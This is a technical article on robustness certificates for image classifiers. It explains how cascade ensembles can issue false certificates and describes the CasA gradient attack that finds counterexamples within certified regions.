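# Attacks on certified ensembles: finding and counting false robustness certificates

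## What a robustness certificate promises and how ensembles combine certificates

A robustness certificate guarantees that no change to a particular input, up to a stated size, can alter a classifier's prediction for it. Researchers developed certificates in response to adversarial examples, which are inputs that differ from an ordinary image or sound by too little for a person to notice but that a trained model gets wrong. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in their tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*, trace the discovery to two independent groups, Biggio and colleagues and Szegedy and colleagues. Researchers then repeatedly proposed defences that held against the known attacks but were later weakened by a stronger or merely better-tuned one. A certificate, by contrast, covers every change up to the stated size, including those that nobody has tried.

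Even models built for certification certify only some of the inputs they classify correctly. One remedy is to combine several models into an ensemble that issues its own certificates. Whether those certificates are true depends on both the models and the rule for combining them. The best-known rule is the cascade, which runs the models in a fixed order and returns the first certified answer. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that a cascade's certificates can be false.

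### Local robustness, certifiers and soundness

A neural classifier computes a score, or logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest one. The margin at an input is the gap between the highest logit and the second highest. A norm measures the size of a change to the input. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change across all pixels. The ε-ball around an input x contains all inputs within distance ε of x. If pixels run from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 allows every pixel to change by a tenth of the full range at once. An ℓ2 ball of radius 1 allows a change of 255 grey levels in one pixel, or of 25 levels in each of 100 pixels, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) calculate in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

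Write F(x) for the label that a model predicts at x. The model is ε-locally robust at x if

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

No model that uses more than one class can be ε-robust at every input, because some inputs lie right beside a decision boundary. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, prove that if a model is ε-robust at two inputs and gives them different labels, the inputs lie more than 2ε apart. Otherwise their midpoint would be within ε of both inputs and would need both labels.

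A certifier is a procedure that returns 1 at an input x if it can guarantee local robustness there, and 0 if it cannot. A certifiable classifier outputs both a label and this certificate bit. Mangal and colleagues call such a classifier sound if it is ε-locally robust at every point of the input space where the bit is 1, including points outside any test set. A counterexample to soundness consists of a certified input x and a second input x′, certified or not, that lies within the ε-ball around x and receives a different label. One counterexample is enough to refute soundness, but no number of failed searches proves it.

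A sound certifier can be incomplete, meaning that it returns 0 at some inputs where the prediction is robust. Nearly all practical certifiers are incomplete. Deciding local robustness exactly is NP-complete for the common ReLU networks, and Cohen and colleagues noted in 2019 that no exact method had scaled beyond about 100,000 activations. Incompleteness makes a certifier less useful but never makes a certificate false. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, instead give up the guarantee at each input. They replace a certifier that takes a lot of compute with a proxy that takes little, and bound how often the proxy approves an input whose prediction a perturbation flips. Their bound holds on average over future inputs, so a particular approval can be wrong, which soundness would rule out.

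Even a true certificate does not guarantee that the prediction is correct. If a model labels a cat picture "dog" and certifies the prediction, the certificate guarantees that the model outputs "dog" for every input in the ball. Certifying correctness would require the true label at prediction time, and Brau and colleagues point out that no current method comes close to having it.

### Certified accuracy, robust accuracy and accuracy under attack

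Evaluators score a certifiable classifier against the true labels. Certified robust accuracy (CRA) is the share of test inputs for which the output equals (correct label, 1). True robust accuracy is the share for which the model is correct and actually ε-locally robust, which is usually infeasible to compute. Empirical robust accuracy (ERA) is the share for which the model is correct and a given attack fails to find an input in the ball that the model labels differently.

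For a sound model these stand in a fixed order:

CRA ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ ERA.

The first inequality follows from soundness, since every correct and certified input is also correct and robust. The second holds for any model because a truly robust input has no adversarial example, so every attack on it fails. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly and is robust at 70 of these, and its certifier certifies 60 of the 70. If an attack succeeds on 12 of the 20 fragile images, the ERA is 78%, and the three quantities in order are 60%, 70% and 78%. A better certifier would raise the 60%, and a better attack would lower the 78%.

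If the ERA is below the CRA at the same radius and on the same test inputs, at least one certificate is false. Readers don't have to trust the attack to accept this, because anyone can confirm an adversarial example by measuring its distance from the original input and running the model on it.

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mangal and colleagues take from Madry and colleagues (2018). It treats the search as an optimisation over the input while the model's weights stay fixed. The attacker first chooses a loss that grows as the model moves away from its original answer, and starts at x or at a random point of the ball. At each step the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves a short way in the direction that raises it. If the step leaves the ball, the attacker projects the point back to the nearest point inside. For an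 ℓ∞ ball one step reads

x′ ← Π(x′ + α · sign(∇ loss(x′))),

where α is the step size and Π the projection, which here just clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. In their MNIST experiments at ε = 0.1, Mangal and colleagues take 100 steps of size 0.004, enough to cross the ball from side to side. PGD follows local slopes and can stall where the loss is flat or has a minor peak, so a failed run leaves open whether an adversarial example exists.

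### Three ways to certify a single model

The 2018 cascades rely on a certifier from Wong and Kolter (2017), *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*. It applies to networks of ReLU units, which pass on a positive number and replace a negative one with zero. The logit vectors that such a network can produce from inputs in the ε-ball form a non-convex set, and searching it exactly takes too long for all but small networks. Wong and Kolter therefore enclose it in a larger convex set. If the input ẑ of a unit lies between a negative bound ℓ and a positive bound u, they replace the exact relation z = max(0, ẑ) with the triangle defined by z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ and (u − ℓ)z ≤ u(ẑ − ℓ). A linear program then gives the smallest lead of the predicted class over a rival, and if the lead is positive against every rival, no input in the ball changes the prediction.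 Solving a linear program for each input and each rival would still be too slow, so they use the dual program, where any feasible solution gives a lower bound on the lead. They compute one such solution with a single backward pass through a slightly modified copy of the network, the "dual network". The same computation, layer by layer, supplies the bounds ℓ and u. The method's only possible error is to return 0 where the model is robust. This can happen because the convex set includes logit vectors that no input in the ball produces, and one of these may change the prediction.

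Lipschitz certificates use a bound on how fast the logits can change. Let yᵢ be the logit of class i, and let Kᵢ be a number such that yᵢ never changes by more than Kᵢ times the distance the input moves. Inside the ε-ball the predicted class j loses at most Kⱼε and a rival i gains at most Kᵢε. The prediction therefore cannot change if

yⱼ > yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε for every i ≠ j,

which is the test that Leino and colleagues apply. The same reasoning also yields a radius. If L bounds the rate of change of the whole logit vector in the ℓ2 norm, the formula of Brau and colleagues certifies every change up to margin / (√2 · L). To get the constants, one can multiply the spectral norms of the layers, a layer's spectral norm being the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For an ordinary network this product is usually so large that the certificates shrink to almost nothing. Leino and colleagues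 therefore build the test into training. They add an extra output equal to the largest right-hand side of the inequality, and training penalises every example on which that output wins. Once the constants are known, a certificate costs one forward pass.

Randomized smoothing requires nothing of the network's architecture. Cohen and colleagues start from any base classifier f and define a new classifier g, whose prediction at x is the class that f returns most often when one adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to x. Suppose f returns the top class with probability at least p and every other class with probability at most r. Then g keeps its prediction for every change of ℓ2 norm below

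R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(r)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 and r = 0.1 the radius is about 0.64. Moving the input shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the worst base classifier for a given shift is one whose boundary is a plane perpendicular to it. Even then a shift shorter than R leaves the top class in front. For a neural network nobody can compute p exactly, so the certifier estimates it by sampling. The algorithm of Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, takes a first batch of noisy copies to pick the candidate class and then samples again to put a lower confidence bound on that class's probability. It abstains unless the bound exceeds one half. A smoothing certificate is thus about g rather than f, and holds with a chosen level of confidence instead of with certainty.

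### Combining certified models

Mangal and colleagues call an ensemble white-box if it needs access to the internals of its models. A common white-box design averages the models' logits and certifies the result as one large network, for example with bounds that require every model's weights. *CEAR* also belongs to this group. In one of its two voting schemes, Sadig and colleagues average the class probabilities of several networks, giving more weight to those with higher certified accuracy, and then apply randomized smoothing to the combination.

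Their own subject is the black-box kind, which they define through query access. An ensemble of n certifiable classifiers is query-access if a fixed function G gives its output at every x as

G((F₁(x), c₁(x)), …, (Fₙ(x), cₙ(x))),

where Fᵢ(x) is the label from model i and cᵢ(x) its certificate bit. G receives n labels and n bits, all of them from the single point x. A smoothed ensemble fails this definition even if it uses only labels, because it evaluates its models at many noisy copies of x for each prediction. The attraction of query access is modularity. A decision tree with one kind of certifier can stand beside a neural network with another, and nobody has to derive a new certification method for the pair. But G has no information about what the models do elsewhere in the ball, apart from what the certificate bits convey.

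The cascade is a query-access rule, and so is voting with suitable conditions on the certificates. In a cascade the order of the models matters. Say that a model accepts x when its certifier returns 1 there. The output at x is

- (Fⱼ(x), 1), where j is the first model that accepts x;
- (Fₙ(x), 0), if no model accepts x.

Suppose three models return (3, 0), (5, 1) and (3, 1) on a handwritten digit. The cascade returns (5, 1). It skips the first model's label because that label has no certificate, and it ignores the third model's output, even though that model certifies a different digit.

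### The cascades of 2018

Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018) introduced the rule to the certification literature in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*. Most of that paper is about larger networks. It extends the dual-network method to architectures with skip connections, and it estimates parts of the bound with random projections so that training scales linearly rather than quadratically with the number of hidden units. The cascade addresses a separate problem, which is that training against a robust bound can leave much of a network's capacity unused. Such training acts as a strong regulariser, and Wong and colleagues found that it often drove many filters and weights to exactly zero.

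Their solution was to train several networks in sequence. They train the first on the whole training set, remove every example it can certify, train the second on the rest, and repeat this for each later network. The removal test uses the network's own predicted label, so an example that the network misclassifies but still certifies is removed too. This matches how the cascade predicts, because no later network determines the prediction for an input that an earlier one certifies. A two-dimensional drawing in the paper shows a first boundary that certifies only three of the data points and a second that can certify all the others once those three are removed.

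Their published prediction procedure differs from the definition above only when no model accepts, in which case it returns "no certificate" instead of the last model's label. CRA is the same under either version. But some of the standard errors that Wong and colleagues report for cascades are lower than the robust errors, which implies that their evaluation did assign labels to uncertified inputs.

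The experiments used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. In the table, robust error is 100% minus CRA, and standard error is test error without an attack. The small network has two convolutional layers, the large one has four, and the ResNet has skip connections.

| Dataset, norm and radius | Network | Robust error, single model | Robust error, cascade | Standard error, single model | Standard error, cascade |
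|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.1 | Small | 4.99% | 3.13% | 1.37% | 3.13% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.1 | Large | 3.67% | 3.42% | 1.08% | 3.18% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.3 | Small | 43.10% | 33.64% | 14.87% | 33.64% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 2/255 | Large | 46.59% | 38.84% | 31.28% | 36.08% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 2/255 | ResNet | 46.11% | 36.41% | 31.72% | 35.93% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | ResNet | 78.22% | 70.95% | 71.33% | 70.77% |
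| MNIST, ℓ2, 1.58 | Small | 56.32% | 25.34% | 13.11% | 20.93% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 36/255 | Large | 49.40% | 41.36% | 40.24% | 41.16% |

The abstract reported improving the state of the art in provable robust error from 5.8% to 3.1% on MNIST at ε = 0.1, and from 80% to 36.4% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. Both new figures come from cascades, but the single ResNet already reached 46.1% on CIFAR-10, so cascading accounts for only about ten points of the improvement there.

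The largest claimed gain by far is on MNIST in the ℓ2 norm, where cascading the small network cut the robust error by more than half, implying a CRA of 74.66%. Three years later, Leino and colleagues reported 63% for a single model at the same norm and radius and said it surpassed all prior approaches by several points, which is true only if cascades are excluded. Mangal and colleagues evaluated the models that Wong and colleagues had released and reproduced the ℓ2 figures, but got somewhat different ones for ℓ∞. For the large CIFAR-10 cascade at 2/255, they report a CRA of 64.87%, while the table above implies 61.16%.

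Wong and colleagues acknowledged that standard error rises along the cascade. They expected this, since cascading in effect pushes the robust and standard errors towards each other. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the small network's standard error more than doubled, but at the largest CIFAR-10 radius it fell slightly.

They ran no attacks because their robust error was meant as an upper bound on the error any attack could cause, and they called empirical attacks orthogonal to a paper on verified performance. The dual bound justifies this for a single network. For a cascade, they counted an input as certified when the first model to accept it certified its own prediction there, but they gave no separate proof that the cascade's prediction stays the same across the ball.

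## Checking whether the cascade rule keeps certificates valid

A cascade's certificate at an input x comes from the first model to accept x. It guarantees that this model's label stays the same across the ε-ball around x, but a different model may answer elsewhere in the ball, and no certificate covers that switch. Mangal and colleagues proved that the switch can make the cascade's certificate false even when every constituent model is sound, so the cascade rule is not what they call soundness-preserving. Their proof doesn't require a trained network or an attack, so a tester can apply the same check to any proposed combination rule before running an experiment.

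### Two sound models and a false certificate

The proof uses two models, F₁ and F₂, and two inputs, x and x′, at most ε apart. Let y and y′ be different labels, and suppose that the models return these labels and certificate bits:

| Input | F₁ | F₂ | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | (y′, 0) | (y, 1) | (y, 1) |
| x′ | (y′, 1) | (y, 0) | (y′, 1) |

F₁ does not accept x, so the cascade returns the certified label y from F₂. F₁ accepts x′, so the cascade returns y′ there. The cascade has certified y at x even though its label changes within distance ε. Both models are still consistent with their own certificates. F₁ gives x the label y′, as its certificate at x′ requires, and F₂ gives x′ the label y, as its certificate at x requires.

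The theorem shows only that some cascades of sound models are unsound. A cascade made of copies of one sound model, for example, is sound. But the error bound that Wong and colleagues claimed for their cascades requires the cascade's prediction to stay constant across the ball, which the soundness of the separate networks does not guarantee.

The proof fixes the models' outputs at only two points. The following example on the number line shows that sound models with those outputs exist. Let the input be a number t and let ε = 1. F₁ labels t blue if t ≥ −0.5 and red otherwise. F₂ labels t red if t < 2 and blue otherwise. Give each model an exact certifier, which returns 1 exactly when the model's label is constant from t − 1 to t + 1. F₁ accepts t if t < −1.5 or t ≥ 0.5, and F₂ accepts t if t < 1 or t ≥ 3.

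| Range of t | F₁ | F₂ | Cascade | Is the cascade's certificate true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t < −1.5 | (red, 1) | (red, 1) | (red, 1) | Yes |
| −1.5 ≤ t < −0.5 | (red, 0) | (red, 1) | (red, 1) | Yes |
| −0.5 ≤ t < 0.5 | (blue, 0) | (red, 1) | (red, 1) | No |
| 0.5 ≤ t < 1 | (blue, 1) | (red, 1) | (blue, 1) | No |
| 1 ≤ t < 1.5 | (blue, 1) | (red, 0) | (blue, 1) | No |
| 1.5 ≤ t < 2 | (blue, 1) | (red, 0) | (blue, 1) | Yes |
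| 2 ≤ t < 3 | (blue, 1) | (blue, 0) | (blue, 1) | Yes |
| t ≥ 3 | (blue, 1) | (blue, 1) | (blue, 1) | Yes |

At t = 0, only F₂ accepts, so the cascade returns certified red. At t = 0.8, which is within distance 1 of t = 0, F₁ accepts and the cascade returns certified blue. Both models certify t = 0.8 with opposite labels, and both certificates are true because each applies to a different function.

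The cascade certifies every point on the line, although its label changes at t = 0.5, so some of its certificates must be false. A sound model never certifies two inputs with different labels within 2ε of each other, so it must leave a gap between its certified red points and its certified blue ones. F₁ leaves a gap from −1.5 to 0.5, and F₂ leaves one from 1 to 3. The cascade fills each model's gap with the other model's certificates, which makes every certificate from −0.5 up to 1.5 false. Reversing the order of the models doesn't help, because the label then changes at t = 1 and the false certificates run from 0 up to 2.

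In this example, the violation at t = 0 occurs because an earlier model starts to accept. A certificate can also fail because the model that issued it stops accepting and the cascade returns a later model's label instead. This happens if we keep F₁ but replace F₂ with a model H that labels t blue if t ≥ 0.3 and red otherwise, again with an exact certifier. At t = 0.8, F₁ certifies blue. At t = 0, neither F₁ nor H accepts, H because its label changes at 0.3, so the cascade returns the label of H, the last model, which is red. The cascade therefore returns (blue, 1) at 0.8 and (red, 0) at 0, and the certificate at 0.8 is false. H also labels t = 0.8 blue, so a certificate can be false even where all the models agree.

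The outcome of this second example depends on what the cascade does when no model accepts. In the procedure published by Wong and colleagues, it returns "no certificate" instead of a label. One could then make the weaker guarantee that no input in the ball receives a different label, though some may receive none. This guarantee holds for the cascade of F₁ and H, because its certified red points end at −0.7 and its certified blue points begin at 0.5, which is more than 1 away. It fails for the cascade of F₁ and F₂, because both conflicting answers are certified.

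### Which models can break a certificate

A short lemma limits where violations can come from. Mangal and colleagues give the argument for it when they explain which models their attack needs to target.

Lemma. If a sound model F accepts x′, and x lies within ε of x′, then F(x) = F(x′).

The proof applies soundness at x′. Since F accepts x′, it gives the label F(x′) to every point within ε of x′. Distance is symmetric, so x is one of those points.

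Suppose the cascade returns (y, 1) at x and a different label y′ at some x′ in the ball. If any model accepts x′, let Fᵢ be the first to do so. The cascade's label at x′ is then Fᵢ(x′) = y′, and by the lemma Fᵢ(x) = y′ too. A model that accepts x′ can therefore break the certificate only if it disagrees with the cascade at x. In the cascade of F₁ and F₂, the certificate for red at t = 0 fails because F₁ labels t = 0 blue, which anyone can check by running F₁ on that input alone.

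The last model is the exception, because it also answers when no model accepts. The lemma does not apply to an uncertified answer, so the last model's label at x′ may differ from its label at x. H was such a case. The exception disappears if the last model's certifier accepts x with label y, since soundness then guarantees that the model outputs y throughout the ball.

Both steps use one radius throughout. If the models' certificates have different radii, the lemma holds only for an x′ whose distance from x is at most the radius certified at x′. The lemma also assumes that each model's certifier is sound, which a tester has to establish separately.

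A tester can use this result to sort the certified inputs before searching for violations. If all models agree at x and the last one accepts, no violation exists and no attack is needed. If a model disagrees or the last model does not accept, a violation is possible but not certain. It occurs only if some point in the ball makes the necessary certifiers fail and either makes the dissenting model's certifier succeed or leaves the last model to answer uncertified. The attack searches for such a point.

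### Certificates that hold for a cascade's own predictions

The lemma also gives two conditions under which the cascade can issue valid certificates. Both are derived here rather than taken from a paper, so their short proofs are worth checking before anyone relies on them. The conditions affect when the cascade issues a certificate but not what it predicts. The first is called the agreement certificate and the second the doubled-radius certificate.

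The agreement certificate returns 1 at x if all models give x the same label y and the last model accepts x. It is sound because the cascade then gives the label y to every x′ within ε of x. If some model accepts x′, the cascade uses the label from the first model that does, which is y by the lemma. If no model accepts x′, the cascade uses the last model's label, and that model's certificate at x guarantees that this label is y.

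This certificate requires the last model to certify the label y, so the last model alone would certify every input that the cascade certifies, with the same label. The cascade's certified robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed that of its last model. In the 2018 cascades, the last model is a poor one to depend on because Wong and colleagues trained it only on the examples that the earlier models could not certify. Mangal and colleagues found almost no overlap between the regions where the successive models perform well. Putting the strongest model last would raise the limit, but only to that model's own certified accuracy.

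No other query-access certificate for the cascade's predictions can do better if it must be sound for every choice of sound models. Suppose the cascade returns the label y at x, but the last model does not accept x. The labels and bits at x are then compatible with a neighbouring x′ that no model accepts and that the last model labels something other than y. Or suppose that some model Fᵢ gives x a label y′ other than y. The labels and bits at x are then compatible with a neighbouring x′ that Fᵢ accepts with label y′ and that no other model accepts. In either case the cascade could return a different label at x′, so the certificate has to be 0.

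The example on the number line shows the same limit. At t = 1.2 and t = 1.7 the models return identical outputs, (blue, 1) from F₁ and (red, 0) from F₂. The cascade is robust at 1.7 but not at 1.2, so a rule that uses only those outputs must withhold the certificate at both points. The agreement certificate accepts t < −0.5 and t ≥ 3, so it excludes the robust points from 1.5 to 3.

A way around the limit is to use more than a yes-or-no bit. Let rⱼ(x) be the radius that the certifier of model Fⱼ can guarantee at x, so that Fⱼ accepts x when rⱼ(x) ≥ ε. Assume that this radius shrinks no faster than the input moves:

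rⱼ(x′) ≥ rⱼ(x) − ‖x′ − x‖.

The doubled-radius certificate returns 1 at x if some model Fⱼ has rⱼ(x) ≥ 2ε and Fⱼ and every earlier model give x the same label y. For any x′ within ε of x, the radius rⱼ(x′) is at least 2ε − ε = ε, so Fⱼ accepts x′. The cascade's label at x′ therefore comes from Fⱼ or from an earlier model that accepts x′, and by the lemma that label is y. Models after Fⱼ are never used anywhere in the ball, so their labels don't affect the result, and the last model needs no special treatment.

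For the cascade of F₁ and F₂, this certificate accepts exactly the points where the cascade is robust. F₁ has radius t + 0.5 at a blue point, which reaches 2 at t = 1.5. F₂ has a red radius of at least 2 at every point below 0, and F₁ agrees with F₂ below −0.5. The certificate therefore accepts t < −0.5 and t ≥ 1.5. The uncertified gap between them has width 2, the same as for each model alone, so combining the models only moves the gap.

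The perfect match is specific to this example. In general, the doubled-radius certificate covers only inputs that some model certifies at 2ε, twice the claimed radius, and certified accuracy can fall steeply as the radius grows. The robust error of the single small MNIST networks of Wong and colleagues was more than eight times as high at radius 0.3 as at radius 0.1, though a separate network was trained for each radius. The certificate can still cover more inputs than any one model certifies at 2ε, because different models may certify different inputs at that radius. Whether it also covers more inputs than the best single model certifies at radius ε depends on how different the models are and how often they agree.

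The assumption about the radius holds for an exact certifier, since moving an input by some distance brings it closer to the decision boundary by at most that distance. It also holds for Lipschitz certificates whose constants are valid over the whole input space, because those constants limit how fast the margin can shrink. For randomized smoothing, it holds if the class probabilities are exact. With sampled estimates, the reported radius varies between runs, so the assumption can fail and the guarantee needs extra care.

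The certifier in the 2018 cascades is not guaranteed to satisfy the assumption. Its dual network multiplies the signal at each undecided ReLU unit by u/(u − ℓ), where ℓ and u are the bounds on the unit's input. A smaller ball gives tighter bounds but also changes the multiplier, which can make the approximation looser at some points. A certificate for the ball of radius 2ε around x therefore does not imply that the certifier will accept every x′ within ε of x. The model's label is constant around each such x′, but the cascade uses the certifier's result, which may still be a rejection. Using the doubled-radius certificate here requires proving that the certifier accepts every such x′, or replacing it with one that does.

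### The abstaining cascade of Blum and colleagues

The doubled ball appears in learning theory for much the same reason. In *Boosting Barely Robust Learners*, Blum, Montasser and colleagues (2022) prove that a learning algorithm whose predictors are robust on only a small share β of the data, say 10%, can be used to build a cascade that is robust on 90%. Their theory allows very general kinds of perturbation, but the description below uses balls of radius ε.

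An adversary takes a natural example x, drawn from the data distribution with true label c(x), and replaces it with some z within distance ε. The predictor receives only z. The robust risk is the probability, over natural examples, that the predictor gives at least one allowed z a label other than c(x). The true labelling is assumed to have zero robust risk, so a perfect predictor exists.

Each trained predictor h is converted into a version that can abstain. At a point z, this version returns h(z) if h gives the same label to every point within ε of z, and abstains otherwise. The cascade returns the answer of the first model that does not abstain. This is the prediction procedure published in 2018 with exact certifiers, except that the output has no certificate bit.

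Training proceeds in rounds, and each new predictor is trained only on natural examples x where no earlier predictor is robust on the ball of radius 2ε around x. If a predictor h is constant on that ball, its abstaining version answers h(x) at every z the adversary can choose, because the ball of radius ε around z lies inside the larger ball. If h is not constant there, the abstaining version may answer at some z and abstain at others, but Blum and colleagues show that any answer it gives is still h(x). This is the lemma on accepting models, with z in place of x′.

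Let e be the largest share of natural examples that a predictor mislabels in its own round, and suppose that each predictor is robust on the doubled ball for at least a share β of the examples in that round. After T rounds the robust risk of the cascade is at most

e/β + (1 − β)ᵀ.

The second term covers examples on which no predictor is robust at radius 2ε. Each round leaves at most a fraction 1 − β of the examples left by the previous round, so at most a fraction (1 − β)ᵀ remain after T rounds. For any other example x, let hⱼ be the first predictor that is robust at radius 2ε. At every allowed z, the cascade outputs the label that hⱼ or an earlier predictor gives to x. The cascade therefore errs only if one of these predictors mislabels the natural example x. The fraction of all examples that reach round i and are mislabelled there is at most (1 − β)ⁱ⁻¹e, and these fractions add up to at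 most e/β.

To bring the robust risk down to a target τ, Theorem 1 of the paper uses T = ln(2/τ)/β rounds and requires a natural error e ≤ βτ/2 in each. With β = 0.1 and τ = 0.1, this means 30 rounds with at most 0.5% natural error in each, and the bound on robust risk is about 9.2%. The guarantee holds with a chosen probability 1 − δ, since the learning algorithm may fail on an unlucky sample. Because the limit on natural error is hard to meet, Blum and colleagues relax it to β/6 by adding a second layer of standard boosting. The new limit doesn't depend on τ, but it is still under 2% for β = 0.1.

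Mangal and colleagues cite this work and the 2018 paper as examples of cascading ensembles and conclude that their certification mechanism is unsound. The criticism applies if one treats every non-abstaining answer as a certificate of radius ε around the received input. The cascade of F₁ and F₂ is a counterexample to that reading, because with exact certifiers it is an instance of the abstaining cascade, answers at every point and changes its label at 0.5. Theorem 1 bounds how often, over the data distribution, an adversary can cause a wrong label, and does not certify individual answers. When models disagree in a way that would break an individual certificate, at least one of them has mislabelled a natural example, and the term e/β already counts those cases.

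One statement in the paper is false for some inputs. In an appendix, Blum and colleagues consider a cascade whose radius halves from one model to the next. They state that the cascade is guaranteed to be robust at the full radius wherever the first model is, and at half the radius wherever only the second model is. The first guarantee is correct because no model comes before the first, but the second fails if the first model disagrees with the second at x and supplies the cascade's answer at a nearby point.

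F₁ and F₂ give a counterexample, with radius 1 for F₁ and 0.5 for F₂. At t = 0.2, F₁ abstains and F₂ answers red. F₂ keeps answering red up to a distance of 1, twice its radius. But at t = 0.6, which is 0.4 away and so within F₂'s radius, F₁ answers blue. The guarantee holds if we also require that the first model either gives x the same label or abstains throughout the ball. The appendix's bound on the average risk does not need this condition, for the same reason as Theorem 1.

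The proof of Theorem 1 also supports the doubled-radius certificate. It bounds the share of examples for which either no predictor is robust at radius 2ε, or the first such predictor or an earlier one mislabels x. For all other examples, the predictors up to and including the first robust one agree on the correct label, and that one has the doubled radius, so the certificate is issued. With exact certifiers, the certified robust accuracy under the doubled-radius certificate is at least 1 − e/β − (1 − β)ᵀ, or about 90.8% in the numerical example. This corollary is also derived here and does not appear in the paper. It replaces the condition that the predictors are all correct, which requires the true label, with the condition that they agree, which a user can check at prediction time.

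### Why robustness at the claimed radius is not enough

The doubled ball greatly reduces coverage. Theorem 8 of Blum and colleagues shows that instead requiring robustness at radius ε on a share β of the data is not enough in general when β is one half or less.

The construction uses infinitely many separate triples of points, each with a positive point, a negative point and a middle point. The adversary can move either outer point to the middle. Every labelling in the class labels the positive points positive and the negative points negative, but the label of each middle point is arbitrary. Because the true labelling has zero robust risk, the data can contain only the outer point from each triple that has the same label as the middle point.

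A learner that ignores the data and flips a coin for every middle label makes no errors on natural examples and is robust on half of them on average. No learner can guarantee a robust risk below one half, because a finite sample reveals the middle labels only for the triples in it, and the distribution may spread over far more triples. The doubled perturbation set excludes this case. The two outer points of a triple share the middle point as a perturbation, so each belongs to the other's doubled set. Since their labels differ, the coin-flipping learner is robust on none of the data with respect to the doubled sets.

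The theorem covers every learning algorithm for this class, not just cascades, but it does not imply that every cascade built at a single radius has false certificates. For β above one half, earlier boosting methods that take a majority vote already work with robustness at the single radius. Blum and colleagues also prove a converse to Theorem 1 for binary classification. Any learner with robust risk τ below one quarter can be turned into one that is robust on the doubled ball for a fraction (1 − τ)/2 of the data, with natural error at most 2τ. Robustness on the doubled ball is therefore necessary and sufficient for learning a robust predictor in their setting.

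Their recipe for robustness at radius ε is therefore to train a network for radius 2ε, keep only the training examples on which it is not robust at 2ε, train the next network on those, and repeat. Wong and colleagues both trained their networks and removed examples at radius ε, so Theorem 1 gives no bound for the 2018 cascades. Such a bound would be weak anyway because of the networks' natural errors. Their single CIFAR-10 ResNet at radius 2/255 has a natural error of 31.72%, so the term e/β would exceed 63% even if the network were robust on half the data at the doubled radius.

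The recipe also needs a certifier that can decide robustness on the doubled ball fast enough to select training examples in every round. In *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, Montasser (2023) does not cover how to build such certifiers but argues that any efficient robust learning probably requires them, because a learner cannot compute its robust loss without one. An incomplete certifier can replace the exact one without invalidating the risk bound, provided it is sound and β counts only the examples for which it accepts every input in the ε-ball. β may then be much smaller than the share of examples on which the predictor is robust.

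## Searching for adversarial inputs inside certified regions

If some model disagrees with the cascade at x, or the last model does not accept x, a tester has to search the ball for a violation. Running PGD on the cascade is difficult because its label depends on which certifiers succeed, and a certificate bit provides no useful gradient. Mangal and colleagues therefore designed the cascade attack (CasA), which takes one constituent model at a time and searches for a point where that model supplies the cascade's label and that label differs from the one at x.

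### The cascade attack step by step

The cascade uses only labels and certificate bits from its constituent models, but the attacker must also be able to differentiate their outputs, because PGD needs gradients. The attacker does not need the true label of x, because CasA starts from the label y that the cascade predicts at x and counts any other label as a success.

The attacker first lists the models worth targeting. By the lemma on accepting models, these are the last model and every Fᵢ with Fᵢ(x) ≠ y. The last model is included because the ensemble also returns its prediction where no model accepts. This selection relies on every constituent certifier being sound. A tester who doubts that can target all the models, which takes longer.

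Write cₖ for the certificate bit of model Fₖ. For a target Fᵢ other than the last model, the attacker looks for a change δ of size at most ε that maximises

cᵢ(x + δ) + Σₖ₍ₖ﹤ᵢ₎ (1 − cₖ(x + δ)).

This objective adds one point if the target accepts and one for each earlier model that does not, so its maximum is i. An input that reaches the maximum is a violation because Fᵢ is the first model to accept it, and by the lemma Fᵢ labels it Fᵢ(x), which differs from y. The objective omits models after Fᵢ because the cascade ignores them once Fᵢ accepts.

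For the last model Fₙ, the attacker maximises

loss(Fₙ(x + δ), y) + Σₖ₍ₖ﹤ₙ₎ (1 − cₖ(x + δ)),

where the loss is the cross-entropy, which grows as the model gives y a lower probability. All earlier models must still reject the point, but the last model only has to output a label other than y. Its own certificate bit is irrelevant.

After each search, the attacker runs the cascade at the point found. If the label differs from y, the attack stops and returns that point. Otherwise the attacker moves to the next target, and if every target fails, the attack returns x unchanged. Because the check uses the cascade's actual output, a search can succeed without reaching its maximum. For example, a search aimed at F₃ may end at a point where F₁ accepts with a label other than y.

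If the loss in the last objective counted as a single point whenever Fₙ's label differs from y, a perfect optimiser would find a violation whenever one exists. At any violating x′, either some model is the first to accept, and that model is a target whose objective reaches its maximum there, or no model accepts and the last objective reaches its maximum. So when the constituent models are sound, CasA's list of targets covers every possible violation. CasA's failures come from the optimisation and the approximations that make it possible.

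### Replacing certificate bits with margins

A certificate bit is constant almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero there and PGD cannot use the objectives as written. In the 2018 cascades, the bit depends only on whether the dual network's lower bounds on the predicted class's lead are all positive. These bounds are differentiable, so an attacker can raise or lower them directly by gradient steps. But each step requires running the certifier of every model involved, which Mangal and colleagues say takes an extremely large amount of computation.

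They therefore also propose surrogate objectives that need only the models' logits. To make the target accept, the attacker minimises the cross-entropy between the target's output at x + δ and Fᵢ(x), the label the target predicts for x. To make the earlier models reject, the attacker minimises the cross-entropy between each of their outputs and the uniform distribution over classes. Both surrogates assume that inputs with larger margins tend to lie further from the decision boundary.

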